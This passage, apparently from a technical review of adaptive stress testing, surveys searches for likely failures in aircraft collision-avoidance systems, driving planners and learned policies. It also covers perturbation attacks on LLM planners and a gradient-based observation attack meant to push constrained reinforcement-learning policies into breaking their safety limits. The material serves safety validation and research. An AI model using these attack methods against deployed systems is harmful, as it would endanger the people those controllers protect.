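Without a limit on new seeds, the search could try a new seed on every visit to a node and gather little information about any of them. For encounters between two aircraft, Lee and colleagues set $k$ to 0.5 and $a$ to 0.85, which gives a node about 25 seeds after 100 visits and about 320 after 2,000.

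The selection rule can pick a seed with a worse average if the search has rarely tried it. Suppose the search has visited a node 12 times, trying seed A ten times with an average of −60 and seed B twice with an average of −90. With Lee and colleagues' setting of $c = 100$, A scores about −10 and B about +21, so the search tries B again.

Because $Q$ is an average, a seed that led to one crash and nineteen harmless runs may have a mediocre value. The crash may also have happened during a rollout, whose steps the tree doesn't store. The algorithm therefore saves the best complete run separately.

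Seeds have no meaningful order. Seed 4182 may produce a strong gust and seed 4183 none, so the search cannot make a gust slightly stronger and can only draw again. It is no more likely than random sampling to draw a single extreme disturbance, such as the altimeter's 4-metre error. The tree helps by keeping draws that bring the system closer to failure and building on them. Suppose a failure requires ten disturbances in a row, each with a probability of one in ten. Random sampling needs about ten billion runs to produce all ten together. A tree search might need only hundreds or thousands, provided that the miss distance shrinks a little after each disturbance.

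In theory, this kind of tree search converges on the best run as the number of iterations grows without limit. Lee and colleagues used 2,000 iterations per encounter, with up to 50 steps in each run, so the search may not have found the best run.

### A neural network as the searcher

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) replaced the tree with a neural network. In its simulations, a car approaches a crosswalk while one or two pedestrians cross. At each step, the network receives each pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car. It outputs the mean of a normal distribution, from which the solver draws six numbers per pedestrian: two for acceleration and four for errors in the car's measurements of position and velocity. The distribution's spread is also learnable but does not depend on the state.

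Training uses trust region policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning method that limits how much each update changes the network. The solver simulates a batch of runs, estimates which disturbances led to better totals than expected, and makes those disturbances more likely in similar states. If a slight turn towards the car improves the total, the next version of the network will turn the pedestrian a little more, a gradual adjustment that seeds do not allow.

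The network can also adjust each disturbance separately. The most likely collision in this scenario needs almost no sensor noise, and the network learned to add very little. Tree search could not do this because a single seed determines all the disturbances at a step, so a seed that produces a useful acceleration also adds unwanted sensor noise. With two pedestrians, the same seed moved both, which made it hard to move one and leave the other on course.

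Koren and colleagues report that the network needed less than 1 per cent of the simulator steps that tree search needed, but their figures support this in only two of three scenarios. In the third, the network needed 800,000 steps and tree search 1.85 million, a ratio of 43 per cent. They multiplied the tree search's average by 100 to represent the repeated runs needed for confidence in its result. A single tree search in that scenario found a collision after about 18,500 steps.

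This solver needs access to the simulator's state and must be retrained for each starting position. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, removed both requirements with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. Its inputs are the starting conditions and its own previous disturbance. If the simulation has no other source of randomness, the starting conditions and past disturbances determine everything that has happened so far, so the network can learn to choose disturbances without access to the state.

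A single recurrent network can cover a continuous range of starting positions and speeds. The test scenario has five starting variables, so dividing each into only three intervals would otherwise require 243 separate training runs. With each variable divided into two intervals, the network found a collision in all 32 regions. Tree search, run only from the centre of each region, found collisions in 21 of them.

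Both neural-network solvers discount future rewards by 1 per cent per step, although Lee and colleagues had ruled out a discount. After 50 steps, the penalty for an unlikely disturbance is 61 per cent of what it would be at the start, so the solver can earn a higher total reward by putting unlikely disturbances late in the run.

They also depend on a penalty for the final distance between car and pedestrian, which guides early training. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) switches this guidance off in its harder scenarios. Go-Explore first uses a tree search to find promising runs, then trains a neural network to improve on them. This helps when the tester has no good measure of closeness to failure, as with a requirement about gear changes.

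### Searching for failures that only one system has

When engineers update a controller, they want to know whether the new version fails where the old one did not. They could run AST on the new version and replay each failure on the old one, but the search would ignore the old version while choosing disturbances. Lee and colleagues' differential adaptive stress testing runs both in parallel simulators and gives them the same seed at each step. The total reward for a pair of runs has three parts:

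- For the new system: $+R_E$ if it fails, or $-d_1$ if it does not.
- For the old system: $-R_E$ if it fails, or $+d_2$ if it does not.
- For both: the sum of their log-likelihoods.

Two simulators that share a seed behave like one larger seeded simulator, so the tree search needs no changes. Lee and colleagues used this method to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was designed to replace. A constrained policy could be compared with an earlier version of itself or with a policy trained without the cost threshold.

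The bonus has to be larger than in ordinary AST because, while the two systems behave alike, they experience the same disturbances and the reward counts each log-likelihood twice. In the earlier example, if the old system misses by the same distance in both runs, the bonus must exceed 89 instead of 44.

The old system's miss distance, $d_2$, can raise the required bonus, $R_E$, much further. Suppose the new system fails in one run while the old one misses by 400 feet. In another run, the new system misses by 150 feet and the old one by 5,000. Ignoring likelihood, the totals are $R_E + 400$ and $5{,}000 - 150 = 4{,}850$, so the failure scores higher only if $R_E$ exceeds 4,450. Capping $d_2$ would prevent this, and a tester has little reason to care how far the old system stays beyond a safe distance.

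A difference in outcome may also come from the disturbances rather than the controllers. The disturbance model depends on the state, so once the two systems behave differently, the same seed can produce different disturbances. The new system may then have met worse conditions in the second half of the run. Replaying its exact disturbances on the old system would help separate the two explanations.

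### When the score is not the likelihood

All of this assumes that the reward at each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, or of its density for continuous disturbances. Several AST papers instead base this reward on the Mahalanobis distance $M$, which measures how far a disturbance lies from the mean. For a single normally distributed number, $M$ is the number of standard deviations from the mean. For several numbers, it also accounts for their different spreads and correlations.

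Koren, Alsaif and colleagues used $-\log(1 + M)$ as the reward at each step. Koren and Kochenderfer used $-M$, as did the Go-Explore study and *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019). Neither substitute ranks whole runs correctly. A small example, not taken from these papers, shows the error.

Suppose a system receives four independent disturbances, one at each step, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It fails if they add up to at least 4, which happens in about 2.3 per cent of random runs. It could fail from a single disturbance of 4 and none at the other steps, or from a disturbance of 1 at every step. The table gives the total score for each of these cases and for an intermediate one. The log-density is relative to a run with no disturbance, and equals minus half the sum of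 the squared disturbances.

| Disturbances | Relative log-density | Sum of $-\log(1+M)$ | Sum of $-M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | −8 | −1.61 | −4 |
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | −4 | −2.20 | −4 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | −2 | −2.77 | −4 |

Four pushes of 1 are the most likely failure, with a density about 400 times that of the single kick ($e^6 \approx 403$). Under $-\log(1+M)$, however, the single kick ranks first and the four equal pushes rank last among all the ways of dividing a total of 4 into pushes in the same direction. Under $-M$, all of these ways tie, so nothing steers a search toward the most likely one.

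Within a single step, both substitutes, $-M$ and $-\log(1+M)$, rank disturbances correctly, because a larger $M$ always means a lower normal density. Koren and Kochenderfer call $M$ a "proxy for the likelihood of an action", which is fair for one action. The error appears when the solver adds up the steps. The logarithm of a normal density falls with the square of $M$, so doubling a disturbance should quadruple the penalty. The penalty only doubles under $-M$, and it less than doubles under $-\log(1+M)$, so both penalize large disturbances too little compared with many small ones. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* recommends a step reward proportional to the log-probability for this reason, but uses $M$ in its car example.

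An engineer who wrongly believes that the likeliest failure is a sudden shock of 4 standard deviations might add a filter for sudden shocks. The filter would do nothing about the gradual build-up, which is far more likely.

It also weakens some published comparisons. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues conclude that their neural network finds more probable collisions than tree search does. In their first scenario, the network's collision scored −62 and the tree search's −131, but each score is a sum of $-\log(1+M)$ over the run's steps. The −62 could come from 20 steps with $M$ at about 21, which gives a relative log-density of about −4,500, and the −131 from 100 steps with $M$ at about 2.7, which gives about −370. The run with the worse score would then be much more probable. There is no evidence that this happened, but the scores don't rule it out.

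The conclusion very probably holds in the second scenario. The network's collision scored −1.7. The lowest relative log-density possible with that score is about −10, which occurs if a single step with $M = 4.5$ accounts for all of it. The tree search scored −38. It drew six random numbers at each step, which lowers the relative log-density by about 3 per step on average, so the sum would fall below −10 within a few steps.

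For normally distributed disturbances, the correct score is $-M^2/2$, where $M$ is the Mahalanobis distance, because it differs from the log-density only by a constant. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) gives this identity in its method for finding the most likely way for a bank's loans to cause a given loss. A tester who has saved the disturbances from an old study can rescore its failures without running the simulator. This corrects the ranking of those failures, but it doesn't find more likely ones that the search may have missed because it used the wrong score.

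Some AST studies use the log-density itself, including *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) and the work of Lee and colleagues. This can bias comparisons between runs of different lengths, because the constant in a normal log-density depends on the spread of the disturbance and its units. With a standard deviation of 1, an undisturbed step adds −0.92 to the total, so the search favours early failures. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the same step adds +1.38, so the search favours later ones. Using $-M^2/2$ drops the constant, so an undisturbed step adds zero.

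Even if the score is correct, a claim to have found the "most likely" failure depends on how well the search worked. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer argue that the most likely failure is useful because no other failure can be more likely, but they also warn that AST can settle on a local optimum. If it does, other failures may be more likely than the one it returns.

The densest failure may also be atypical. In the four-disturbance example, the densest failure has a relative log-density of −2, while failures in random runs average about −4.4, because their disturbances are uneven and often add up to more than 4. Many failures of lower density can together be far more probable than those close to the densest one. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) criticises optimisation-based searches because they tend to converge on a single failure.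 Its method instead trains a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, to produce disturbances from the whole range of failures.

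## What adaptive stress testing found in aircraft and cars

The US Federal Aviation Administration gave Lee and colleagues their prototypes of ACAS X during the system's development. The system was already very safe in simulation. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran a later prototype through about six million two-aircraft encounters, about one in 5,700 ended in a near mid-air collision, compared with one in 4,600 for TCAS. Stress testing was a way to learn what these rare failures looked like.

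These tests used reinforcement learning only to search for failures. ACAS X's developers computed its decisions in advance from a probabilistic model of encounters rather than learning them, and TCAS follows hand-written rules.

### Near mid-air collisions with ACAS X

ACAS X issues instructions to pilots, called advisories, about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. For each of 100 two-aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues drew the starting positions and speeds from a statistical model of US air traffic, fitted to radar records. They held these fixed while the search controlled how the pilots flew when not following an advisory. The simulated sensors had no noise, and the pilots followed every advisory perfectly, starting five seconds after a first advisory and three seconds after a change.

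The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. In a second set of 100, three aircraft started on a circle and flew towards its centre, and the search found near mid-air collisions in 25 of them. Lee and colleagues also ran random sampling on the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time as tree search, and random sampling found no failures at any of the budgets they compared.

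Most of the failures had several causes, and many involved bad timing. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after the first advisory but before the pilots had begun to respond, so one pilot started to climb from below the other aircraft, and a reversed advisory came too late. In others, a pilot manoeuvred sharply against the advisory during the five-second delay, or an aircraft in level flight suddenly climbed or dived towards another as they were about to pass.

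The three-aircraft tests exposed a fault in how the aircraft coordinate. Two aircraft with collision-avoidance systems exchange messages so that they do not both climb or both descend. With three aircraft, the messages still pass between pairs, so one aircraft can receive conflicting messages from the other two. Normally it stays level while the others go above and below it. In the failures, all three received conflicting messages, so they followed the same vertical instruction and closed in on each other without separating vertically.

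The ACAS X team already knew about this fault, and the developers of both ACAS X and TCAS were working on it, so the result is good evidence that the search can find real design faults but weaker evidence that it can find faults experts have missed.

Lee and colleagues reported their findings to the developers, who used them to assess the remaining risk and guide later versions. The findings also became part of the certification case for ACAS X, which the US aviation standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018. Not every failure justified a change. For example, intervening earlier in case a pilot suddenly dives would make ACAS X issue more unnecessary alerts in ordinary traffic. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* later applied a neural-network searcher to a prototype of ACAS sXu, the version for small drones.

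### ACAS X against TCAS

The differential tests looked for encounters in which one system fails and the other does not. Lee and colleagues searched in both directions, with each system in turn as the one that fails. In each direction, they kept the ten best runs from each of 2,700 starting conditions, or 27,000 runs.

| System that fails | System that does not | Failing runs | Starting conditions they came from |
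|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

Lee and colleagues point out that TCAS had 39 per cent more failing runs than ACAS X. The starting conditions are a better basis for comparison, because several runs from the same start may be small variations on one failure. The searches found failures from 22 starting conditions for TCAS and 10 for ACAS X. If the two systems were equally easy to defeat, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in twenty, so the evidence is moderate. The counts measure how often a search succeeded, which is at most indirect evidence of how often either system would fail in service. The large random simulations are better evidence of that, and they also favour ACAS X.

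The individual failures are more informative than the totals. ACAS X issues about half as many alerts as TCAS, partly because it waits longer before alerting. In one ACAS X failure, an aircraft turned while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS avoided the collision by advising both pilots earlier. In another, the aircraft missed each other under TCAS, which issued no advisory. ACAS X advised both pilots to level off, then strengthened its advice after the aircraft had crossed in altitude, which brought them back together.

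TCAS failed differently. In one encounter, it issued its first advisories just as the aircraft were crossing in altitude, then reversed them. The pilots responded late each time, so the aircraft crossed three times and nearly collided on the third. Lee and colleagues suspect that ACAS X did better because it estimates the other aircraft's climb rate more accurately, from altitude reports rounded to the nearest 25 feet.

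### The pedestrian crossing

In Koren and colleagues' deliberately simple crosswalk test, a car approaches at 25 miles per hour on an empty two-lane road, and the search controls the pedestrians and the car's measurement errors. The first two scenarios each have one pedestrian, who starts 2 metres from the centre of the car's lane in the first and 4 metres in the second. The third has two pedestrians, who cross from opposite sides.

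The car used the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the vehicle ahead, so it was not a learned policy either. The researchers modified the model to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead. It ignored anyone still on the pavement.

Tree search and the neural-network searcher both found collisions in every scenario. The table gives the average number of simulator steps for a single tree search, which the published figures multiply by 100. Scores closer to zero are better.

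| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, one tree search | 4.9 million | 18,500 | 16.1 million |
| Steps, neural network | 800,000 | 800,000 | 1 million |
| Score, tree search | −131 | −38 | −161 |
| Score, tree search, with sensor noise set to zero | −71 | −15 | −104 |
| Score, neural network | −62 | −1.7 | −52 |
| Who was to blame | Pedestrian | Car | Pedestrian |

In the first scenario, almost all of the tree search's disadvantage came from sensor noise that it could not remove. (These scores are the ones that can misrank whole runs, so the gaps between them are only a rough guide to likelihood.)

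Only the second scenario revealed a fault that an engineer could fix. The pedestrian walked almost straight across at a normal pace, and the car reacted too late because it did not respond to the pedestrian at all until they had left the kerb. Koren and colleagues suggest making the car monitor the area beyond the edge of the road. This failure needed hardly any disturbance, so a few ordinary simulations might well have revealed it. In the other two scenarios, a pedestrian turned into the path of the car, and a designer can learn very little from that.

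### Unavoidable and repeated collisions

In their 2019 study of modified rewards, Corso and colleagues identified two faults in adaptive stress testing. It tends to find collisions that the car could not have avoided, and to find the same kind of collision repeatedly. The basic reward encourages both faults because it is the same for every collision, regardless of who caused it or whether that kind has been found before.

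For the first fault, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that assigns blame for an accident. RSS defines a minimum safe distance for a car approaching something in its lane. If the obstacle is not moving along the road, the distance is

$$d = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2b},$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $\rho$ its reaction time, $a$ the most it may accelerate while reacting, and $b$ how hard it must then brake. There is a similar rule for sideways distance. Once both distances are too short, the car has to respond properly, for example by braking at $b$ or harder. Any step at which it does not is improper.

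Corso and colleagues counted a collision as a failure only if the share of improper steps exceeded a chosen level. They trained a searcher with each reward and drew 1,000 runs from each searcher. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. With the RSS reward, the car drove improperly at some point in every collision run, and for more than a quarter of the run in most of them. In a typical case, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

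Who is blamed depends on the settings. At 11.1 metres per second, with the study's reaction time of zero and braking of 0.7 times gravity, the safe distance is 9 metres. With a reaction time of half a second and the study's limit on acceleration, it is 15.5 metres. A car that starts braking at 12 metres is therefore on time under the first settings but late under the second.

The printed reward also has a sign error. A run that doesn't count as a failure receives $-\alpha - \beta f$, where $f$ is the share of improper steps, but the second minus sign should be a plus. With a positive $\beta$, the printed version penalizes the searcher more when the car drives worse, although the stated aim is to lead the searcher towards bad driving.

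To reduce repetition, the search gives a higher reward for collisions that differ from earlier ones. To compare two collisions, it splits their paths into the same number of segments and averages the distance between matching segments. The reward for a new collision is proportional to its average distance from the best failures so far. Corso and colleagues tested this with two cars and two pedestrians, counting anything closer than half a metre as a failure, and asked for 25 failures each time.

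| Type of failure | Original reward | Dissimilarity reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian too close, caused by the pedestrian | 25 | 15 |
| Pedestrian too close, caused by the car | 0 | 4 |
| Second car too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

In all 25 of the original failures, a pedestrian walked up to a car that had stopped. With the new reward, the search found two more types of failure in the same number of iterations, but the pedestrian was still at fault in most cases. Combining the two remedies might help, though Corso and colleagues left that for later work. Both remedies also change the search objective. A bonus for novelty may steer the search toward an unusual failure instead of a more likely one, and two paths that are far apart on the road can still lead to failures with the same cause.

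### A commercial truck

Both faults were still present in 2026, when *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* described the first test of AST on a commercial driving planner. The planner, from the trucking company Torc Robotics, uses a hierarchy of rules to choose paths, then optimises them. It is not a learned policy. In the test, another vehicle cut in front of the truck, and the search added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

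Random sampling produced no collisions with this planner in 2,000 runs. When the Intelligent Driver Model replaced it, 40 per cent of runs ended in a collision. This suggests that car studies using that model tested a driver that was easy to make crash, although their scenarios differed from this one.

The trained AST searcher caused a collision in 94.6 per cent of 300 runs. When the researchers moved the cut-in 5 metres closer or further away, it caused a collision in all 100 runs at each distance. But its collisions all followed a similar pattern. Diffusion-based sampling caused collisions in only 3.1 per cent of runs and used about 20 times as much computation per collision. Its failures were more varied and far more probable, with an average log-density of about −1,490, against −2,870 for AST. Differences in run length could explain part of this gap, but the failures AST found were apparently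 far less probable than the most likely one.

Four of the diffusion method's nine collisions were unavoidable, because the truck could not have braked hard enough to prevent them. That left five planner failures in 300 runs, or 1.7 per cent. Neither this figure nor the 94.6 per cent is an estimate of how often the truck would crash on the road, because both methods choose disturbances to cause crashes.

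### Tests of learned policies

Air traffic control is one of the few areas where researchers have stress-tested a policy trained by reinforcement learning. In *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*, Guo, Brittain and Wei tested a policy that keeps airliners apart by adjusting their speeds. Each simulated episode had 30 aircraft on two crossing routes. The policy controlled most of them, and a trained adversary controlled one, two or five. Every 12 seconds, each aircraft could slow down, hold its speed or accelerate, but none could leave its route.

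The table gives the number of aircraft per episode that came into conflict with another aircraft, averaged over 200 episodes. In the baseline, the adversarial aircraft chose their actions at random.

| Adversarial aircraft | Trained adversary | Random actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 3.89 | 2.12 |
| 5 | 5.30 | 5.20 |

Training the adversaries helped considerably when there were one or two of them, but hardly at all when there were five. These totals include the adversarial aircraft. If each conflict involves two aircraft, a single trained adversary caused a conflict with an aircraft under the policy in about 92 per cent of episodes, and a random one in about 52 per cent. The policy was easy to defeat, since even random speed changes often made it fail.

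Conflicts between two aircraft that both follow the policy are more informative, because the adversary can cause them only indirectly. With two adversaries, training the adversaries raised the number of aircraft in such conflicts from 0.21 to 0.34 per episode. With five, the number was lower than for random actions. In further tests, some aircraft could not receive information about the others and held their speed. The trained adversary caused more of these conflicts in 9 of the 12 settings.

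Guo and colleagues also ran a search without adversaries, using Bayesian optimisation to vary the minimum and maximum speeds of all aircraft. The worst setting it found put 5.4 aircraft per episode in conflict, more than five trained adversaries did. The worst randomly chosen setting put 2.6 in conflict. However, the search could narrow the speed range to as little as 20 knots, which leaves little room for a policy that separates aircraft only by changing their speed. Some of these conflicts may therefore have been unavoidable, like a collision in which a pedestrian walks into a stopped car.

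The adversary's reward depended only on its distance from the nearest aircraft. Because the reward ignored likelihood, the method was falsification, although the paper calls it adaptive stress testing. The results show that the policy is vulnerable to uncooperative traffic, but not which failures are likely.

Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, had the same difficulty when testing a learned policy for motorway driving. Their search chose lane changes, braking and acceleration for the eight nearest vehicles, but they had no good model of how likely each combination was. They asked people to label simulated situations as dangerous or safe, trained a neural network on the labels, and rewarded the search for situations that the network classed as dangerous. In one of two test set-ups, the median share of unsafe steps in a failing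 run was 32 per cent with this reward and 21 per cent with a reward based on the distance to the car ahead. The labels help find runs with more dangerous driving, but they do not replace a disturbance model, because a dangerous situation may also be very rare.

Other recent searches also leave out likelihood. In *Exploring Critical Testing Scenarios for Decision-Making Policies*, Xu, Pei and colleagues (2024) used a language model to propose new starting conditions. On a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning, their method found 297 failures in 2,000 tests, against 80 for MDPFuzz, an older tool that changes promising scenarios at random. On a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, the system for larger drones, it found 150 in 3,000 tests, against 56. But when the researchers divided the possible states into cells, both sets of ACAS Xu failures passed through 43 cells. MDPFuzz was also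 a weak baseline on this system, where it did worse than purely random testing.

Raw counts can also mislead because many searches start from failures that the policy made during training. *DreamTest* (2026) notes that such a search may only replay these failures, and that the final policy may no longer fail in those situations. Its evaluation therefore reruns every case with the final policy and counts only new failures. Its search method uses a learned model of the environment to predict which cases will fail, and on average it found more new failures than earlier methods on each of its three benchmarks.

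Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, apply the tree search to language models that drive a car, land a spacecraft or steer a robot through a crowd. They freeze a scene at one moment and let the search remove sensor readings, add noise or reword the prompt. The search earns a reward when the model's repeated answers to the same scene become more varied or its actions become worse. The driving task has only 240 possible prompts per scene, so the tree search mainly saves money by avoiding the 24,000 answers needed to test every prompt five times in 20 scenes. The search treats the loss of any sensor as equally likely, though the researchers note that a tester could change this.

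None of these studies reports testing a constrained policy. The closest case may be the drone-separation policy in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026), which has almost no near mid-air collisions while satellite navigation is accurate. It learned separation through penalties in its reward, without an explicit constraint.

### Errors in the disturbance model

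A failure that adaptive stress testing reports as likely is likely only according to the disturbance model. Lee and colleagues note that their simulator left out the effect of traffic alerts, which ACAS X issues to warn a pilot of a nearby aircraft before telling the pilot to climb or descend. A pilot who has received an alert is less likely to dive suddenly towards the other aircraft, so such dives are even rarer in practice than the model implies. If the alerts make such a dive ten times rarer, its log-likelihood should be 2.3 lower, which could be enough to make a different failure rank as the most likely.

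The model also assumed that pilots always obeyed advisories after a fixed delay and that sensors were perfect, so the search could not find failures that require a pilot to ignore an advisory or a sensor to misread an altitude.

The likelihood also left out the starting conditions. For two aircraft, these came from real traffic data, but Lee and colleagues doubted whether aircraft could normally reach the starting positions in one of the ACAS X failures. For three aircraft, the starting conditions came from the artificial circle. The coordination failure had a density of $5.8 \times 10^{-7}$, many times higher than the $1.0 \times 10^{-16}$ of another three-aircraft failure, but these densities reflect only what the pilots did after the start, not how often three aircraft converge on one point.

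The pedestrian model of Koren and colleagues had a similar weakness. On average, its pedestrians held their course whether or not a car was coming. Real pedestrians often stop or step back, so the model probably made some collisions look too likely. The researchers acknowledge that pedestrians' behaviour may depend on the car's position and on how attentive they are.

Instead of measuring real sensor errors, the researchers in the truck study used the largest errors that a specification would allow. At a distance of 50 metres, the error along the road had a standard deviation of 2 metres. They argue that a truck with better sensors should be at least as safe as in the simulation. This holds if real errors are independent from one reading to the next, as in the model. The average of ten independent errors of this size has a standard deviation of 0.63 metres. If a sensor always reads 1 metre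 too far, its error is smaller than the specified standard deviation at every reading, but averaging does not reduce it.

### From a cheap simulator to a detailed one

A failure can also come from the simulator. Detailed simulators model the sensors, the vehicle's physics and the full driving software, but they are slow, and a search may need tens of thousands of steps. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) first search a faster, less detailed simulator and then look for a similar failure in the detailed one.

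They make the transfer with the backward algorithm, which learns from a single example by starting near its end. Suppose the cheap simulator produces a collision at step 50. The search goes as follows:

1. Replay the same disturbances in the detailed simulator up to step 40, and train the searcher to cause a collision from there.
2. When it succeeds, move the starting point back 4 steps and train again. The searcher may depart from the original disturbances if others work better.
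3. If it reaches a limit on training without a collision, move back anyway. After five such moves in a row, reject the failure as a product of the cheap simulator.
4. Otherwise, continue until the searcher can cause a collision from the beginning.

Starting near the end makes each problem short. It also exposes many false failures early, before the searcher has spent much time on them.

The researchers tried this on the pedestrian crossing with four kinds of difference between the simulators. The table gives the number of steps needed to find a failure. "Reused searcher" means that training in the detailed simulator began with the network from the less detailed one.

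| What the cheap simulator simplified | Detailed only | Backward algorithm, new searcher | Backward algorithm, reused searcher | Cheap steps beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 25,600 |
| Values rounded to one decimal place | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 57,200 |
| No filtering of noisy measurements | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 112,000 |
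| Much simpler perception system | 135,000 | 6,330 | not possible | 100,000 |

The method needed 5 to 44 per cent as many detailed steps as a direct search, but these figures exclude its quick steps. In the third case, even with a reused searcher, the method saves time only if a quick step takes less than about 38 per cent as long as a detailed one. A reused searcher also sometimes failed to find any collision where a new one succeeded, possibly because it had stopped exploring. The researchers suggest trying the reused searcher first, then a new one if it fails.

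A trial on DriveSim, a detailed simulator from the chip company NVIDIA, shows how searching first in a faster simulator can save time. The search took 265,450 steps in the faster simulator and then 4,060 in DriveSim. The DriveSim steps took 10 hours, or about 9 seconds each, so running the first 265,450 there would have taken about 27 days. The researchers did not run a search entirely in DriveSim for comparison, and the car still used the modified Intelligent Driver Model.

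Starting from the low-fidelity simulator's failures also narrows the search. If a perception system fails only in low sunlight and that simulator doesn't model the sun, its failures won't lead the search to the low-sunlight ones. Koren and colleagues accept this when the aim is to find one likely and instructive failure, but warn that it could seriously distort an estimate of the total failure probability.

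Two simulators can agree without either matching reality. For aircraft, flight tests provide some evidence of whether a simulator is accurate. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), developers use flight tests partly to check their simulation tools, but cost and safety limit the tests to a few scripted encounters in which the aircraft stay safely apart. The tests can therefore check a simulator in ordinary encounters, but not in the near mid-air collisions that a stress test finds.

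## Attacks on what a constrained policy observes

The searches described so far mostly changed the world around a controller, for example by making a pilot dive, a pedestrian turn or a vehicle cut in. An observation attack changes only the readings that reach the policy under test. It needs no disturbance model, because the attacker may use any change within the perturbation budget, however unlikely.

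*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) studied attacks on the observations of ordinary policies, where the damage is lost reward. In 2022, Liu and colleagues found a weakness specific to constrained policies. A well-trained policy that only maximizes reward already earns about as much as it can, so false readings can only lower its reward. A constrained policy has usually given up some reward to keep its cost down. False readings can push it back towards the behaviour that training discouraged, which raises both its reward and its cost. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) points out that when a policy is constrained, adversaries that act on the environment itself can also aim at violations instead of poor performance.

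### Why the best permitted policy sits at its limit

Liu and colleagues call a policy "tempting" if it earns more reward than the best policy that meets the cost threshold. Every tempting policy therefore breaks the constraint, since a policy that met the threshold could not earn more than that best policy.

Whether a task has tempting policies depends on the threshold. A task that rewards a robot for speed but also sets a speed limit usually has many. If the threshold is so high that even the fastest policy stays below it, the task has none and the constraint has no effect.

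Where tempting policies exist, the best permitted policy $\pi^*$ spends its whole allowance, so that $J_C(\pi^*) = d$. The proof assumes that some allowance is left over and uses it to build a better policy. Suppose the threshold is 5 and the supposed best policy earns 500 at an average cost of 1. A tempting policy $\pi'$ earns 700 at an average cost of 41. At the start of each run, toss a biased coin that picks the tempting policy with probability

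$$\alpha = \frac{d - J_C(\pi^*)}{J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi^*)} = \frac{5 - 1}{41 - 1} = 0.1,$$

and follow the chosen policy until the run ends. The average cost is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 41 = 5$, which the constraint allows. The average reward is $0.9 \times 500 + 0.1 \times 700 = 520$, so the first policy was not the best after all.

This mixture keeps to the limit only on average, because one run in ten has a cost of about eight times the threshold. It also requires a memory of the coin toss, which a policy that sees only the present state lacks. Liu and colleagues therefore extend the class of policies to include this memory. They argue that most tasks don't need it, because some ordinary policy will have a cost of exactly 5. Their argument shows that such a policy exists, but not that it is the best one.

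The result also describes an optimum that training may not reach. The policies that Liu and colleagues attacked had a cost threshold of 5 and average costs of 0 to 4.6 in ordinary simulation. One of them averaged 0.16, far below the threshold. It may still have been close to a physical limit, because a robot can run just below its speed limit all the time and incur almost no cost.

### The maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks

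Write $\nu(s)$ for the altered observation that the policy receives in true state $s$, and $\pi \circ \nu$ for the policy acting on altered observations. Liu and colleagues proposed two attacks, each of which chooses $\nu$ within the perturbation budget:

$$\nu_{\text{MC}} = \arg\max_\nu J_C(\pi \circ \nu), \qquad \nu_{\text{MR}} = \arg\max_\nu J_R(\pi \circ \nu).$$

Like the maximum-cost attack, the maximum-reward attack can make a policy break the constraint, even though it has the same goal as training. The deceived policy still takes some action in every true state, so the policy and the attack together amount to another policy for the same task. If that combined policy earns more reward than the best permitted one, it is called tempting, and every tempting policy breaks the constraint.

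This guarantee applies only to attacks that raise the reward above that of the best permitted policy. An attack on a mediocre policy may raise its reward without causing any violation, because that policy can still improve within the limit.

Liu and colleagues call an attack effective if it raises the average cost at all, and stealthy if it does not lower the reward. They reason that operators can easily monitor speed or progress towards a goal, whereas a safety breach may give no signal until something collides.

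To compute either attack, they use a critic, a neural network that estimates the total future cost $Q_C(s, a)$, or reward $Q_R(s, a)$, of taking action $a$ in state $s$. At each step of the run, the maximum-cost attack works as follows:

1. Start with the true observation $s$ as the candidate $\tilde{s}$.
2. Feed the candidate to the policy, and use the critic to score the resulting action in the true state, $Q_C(s, \pi(\tilde{s}))$.
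3. Follow the gradient to change the candidate slightly in the direction that raises the score. Pull back any reading that has moved further from its true value than the budget allows.
4. Repeat up to 200 times, then pass the result to the policy.

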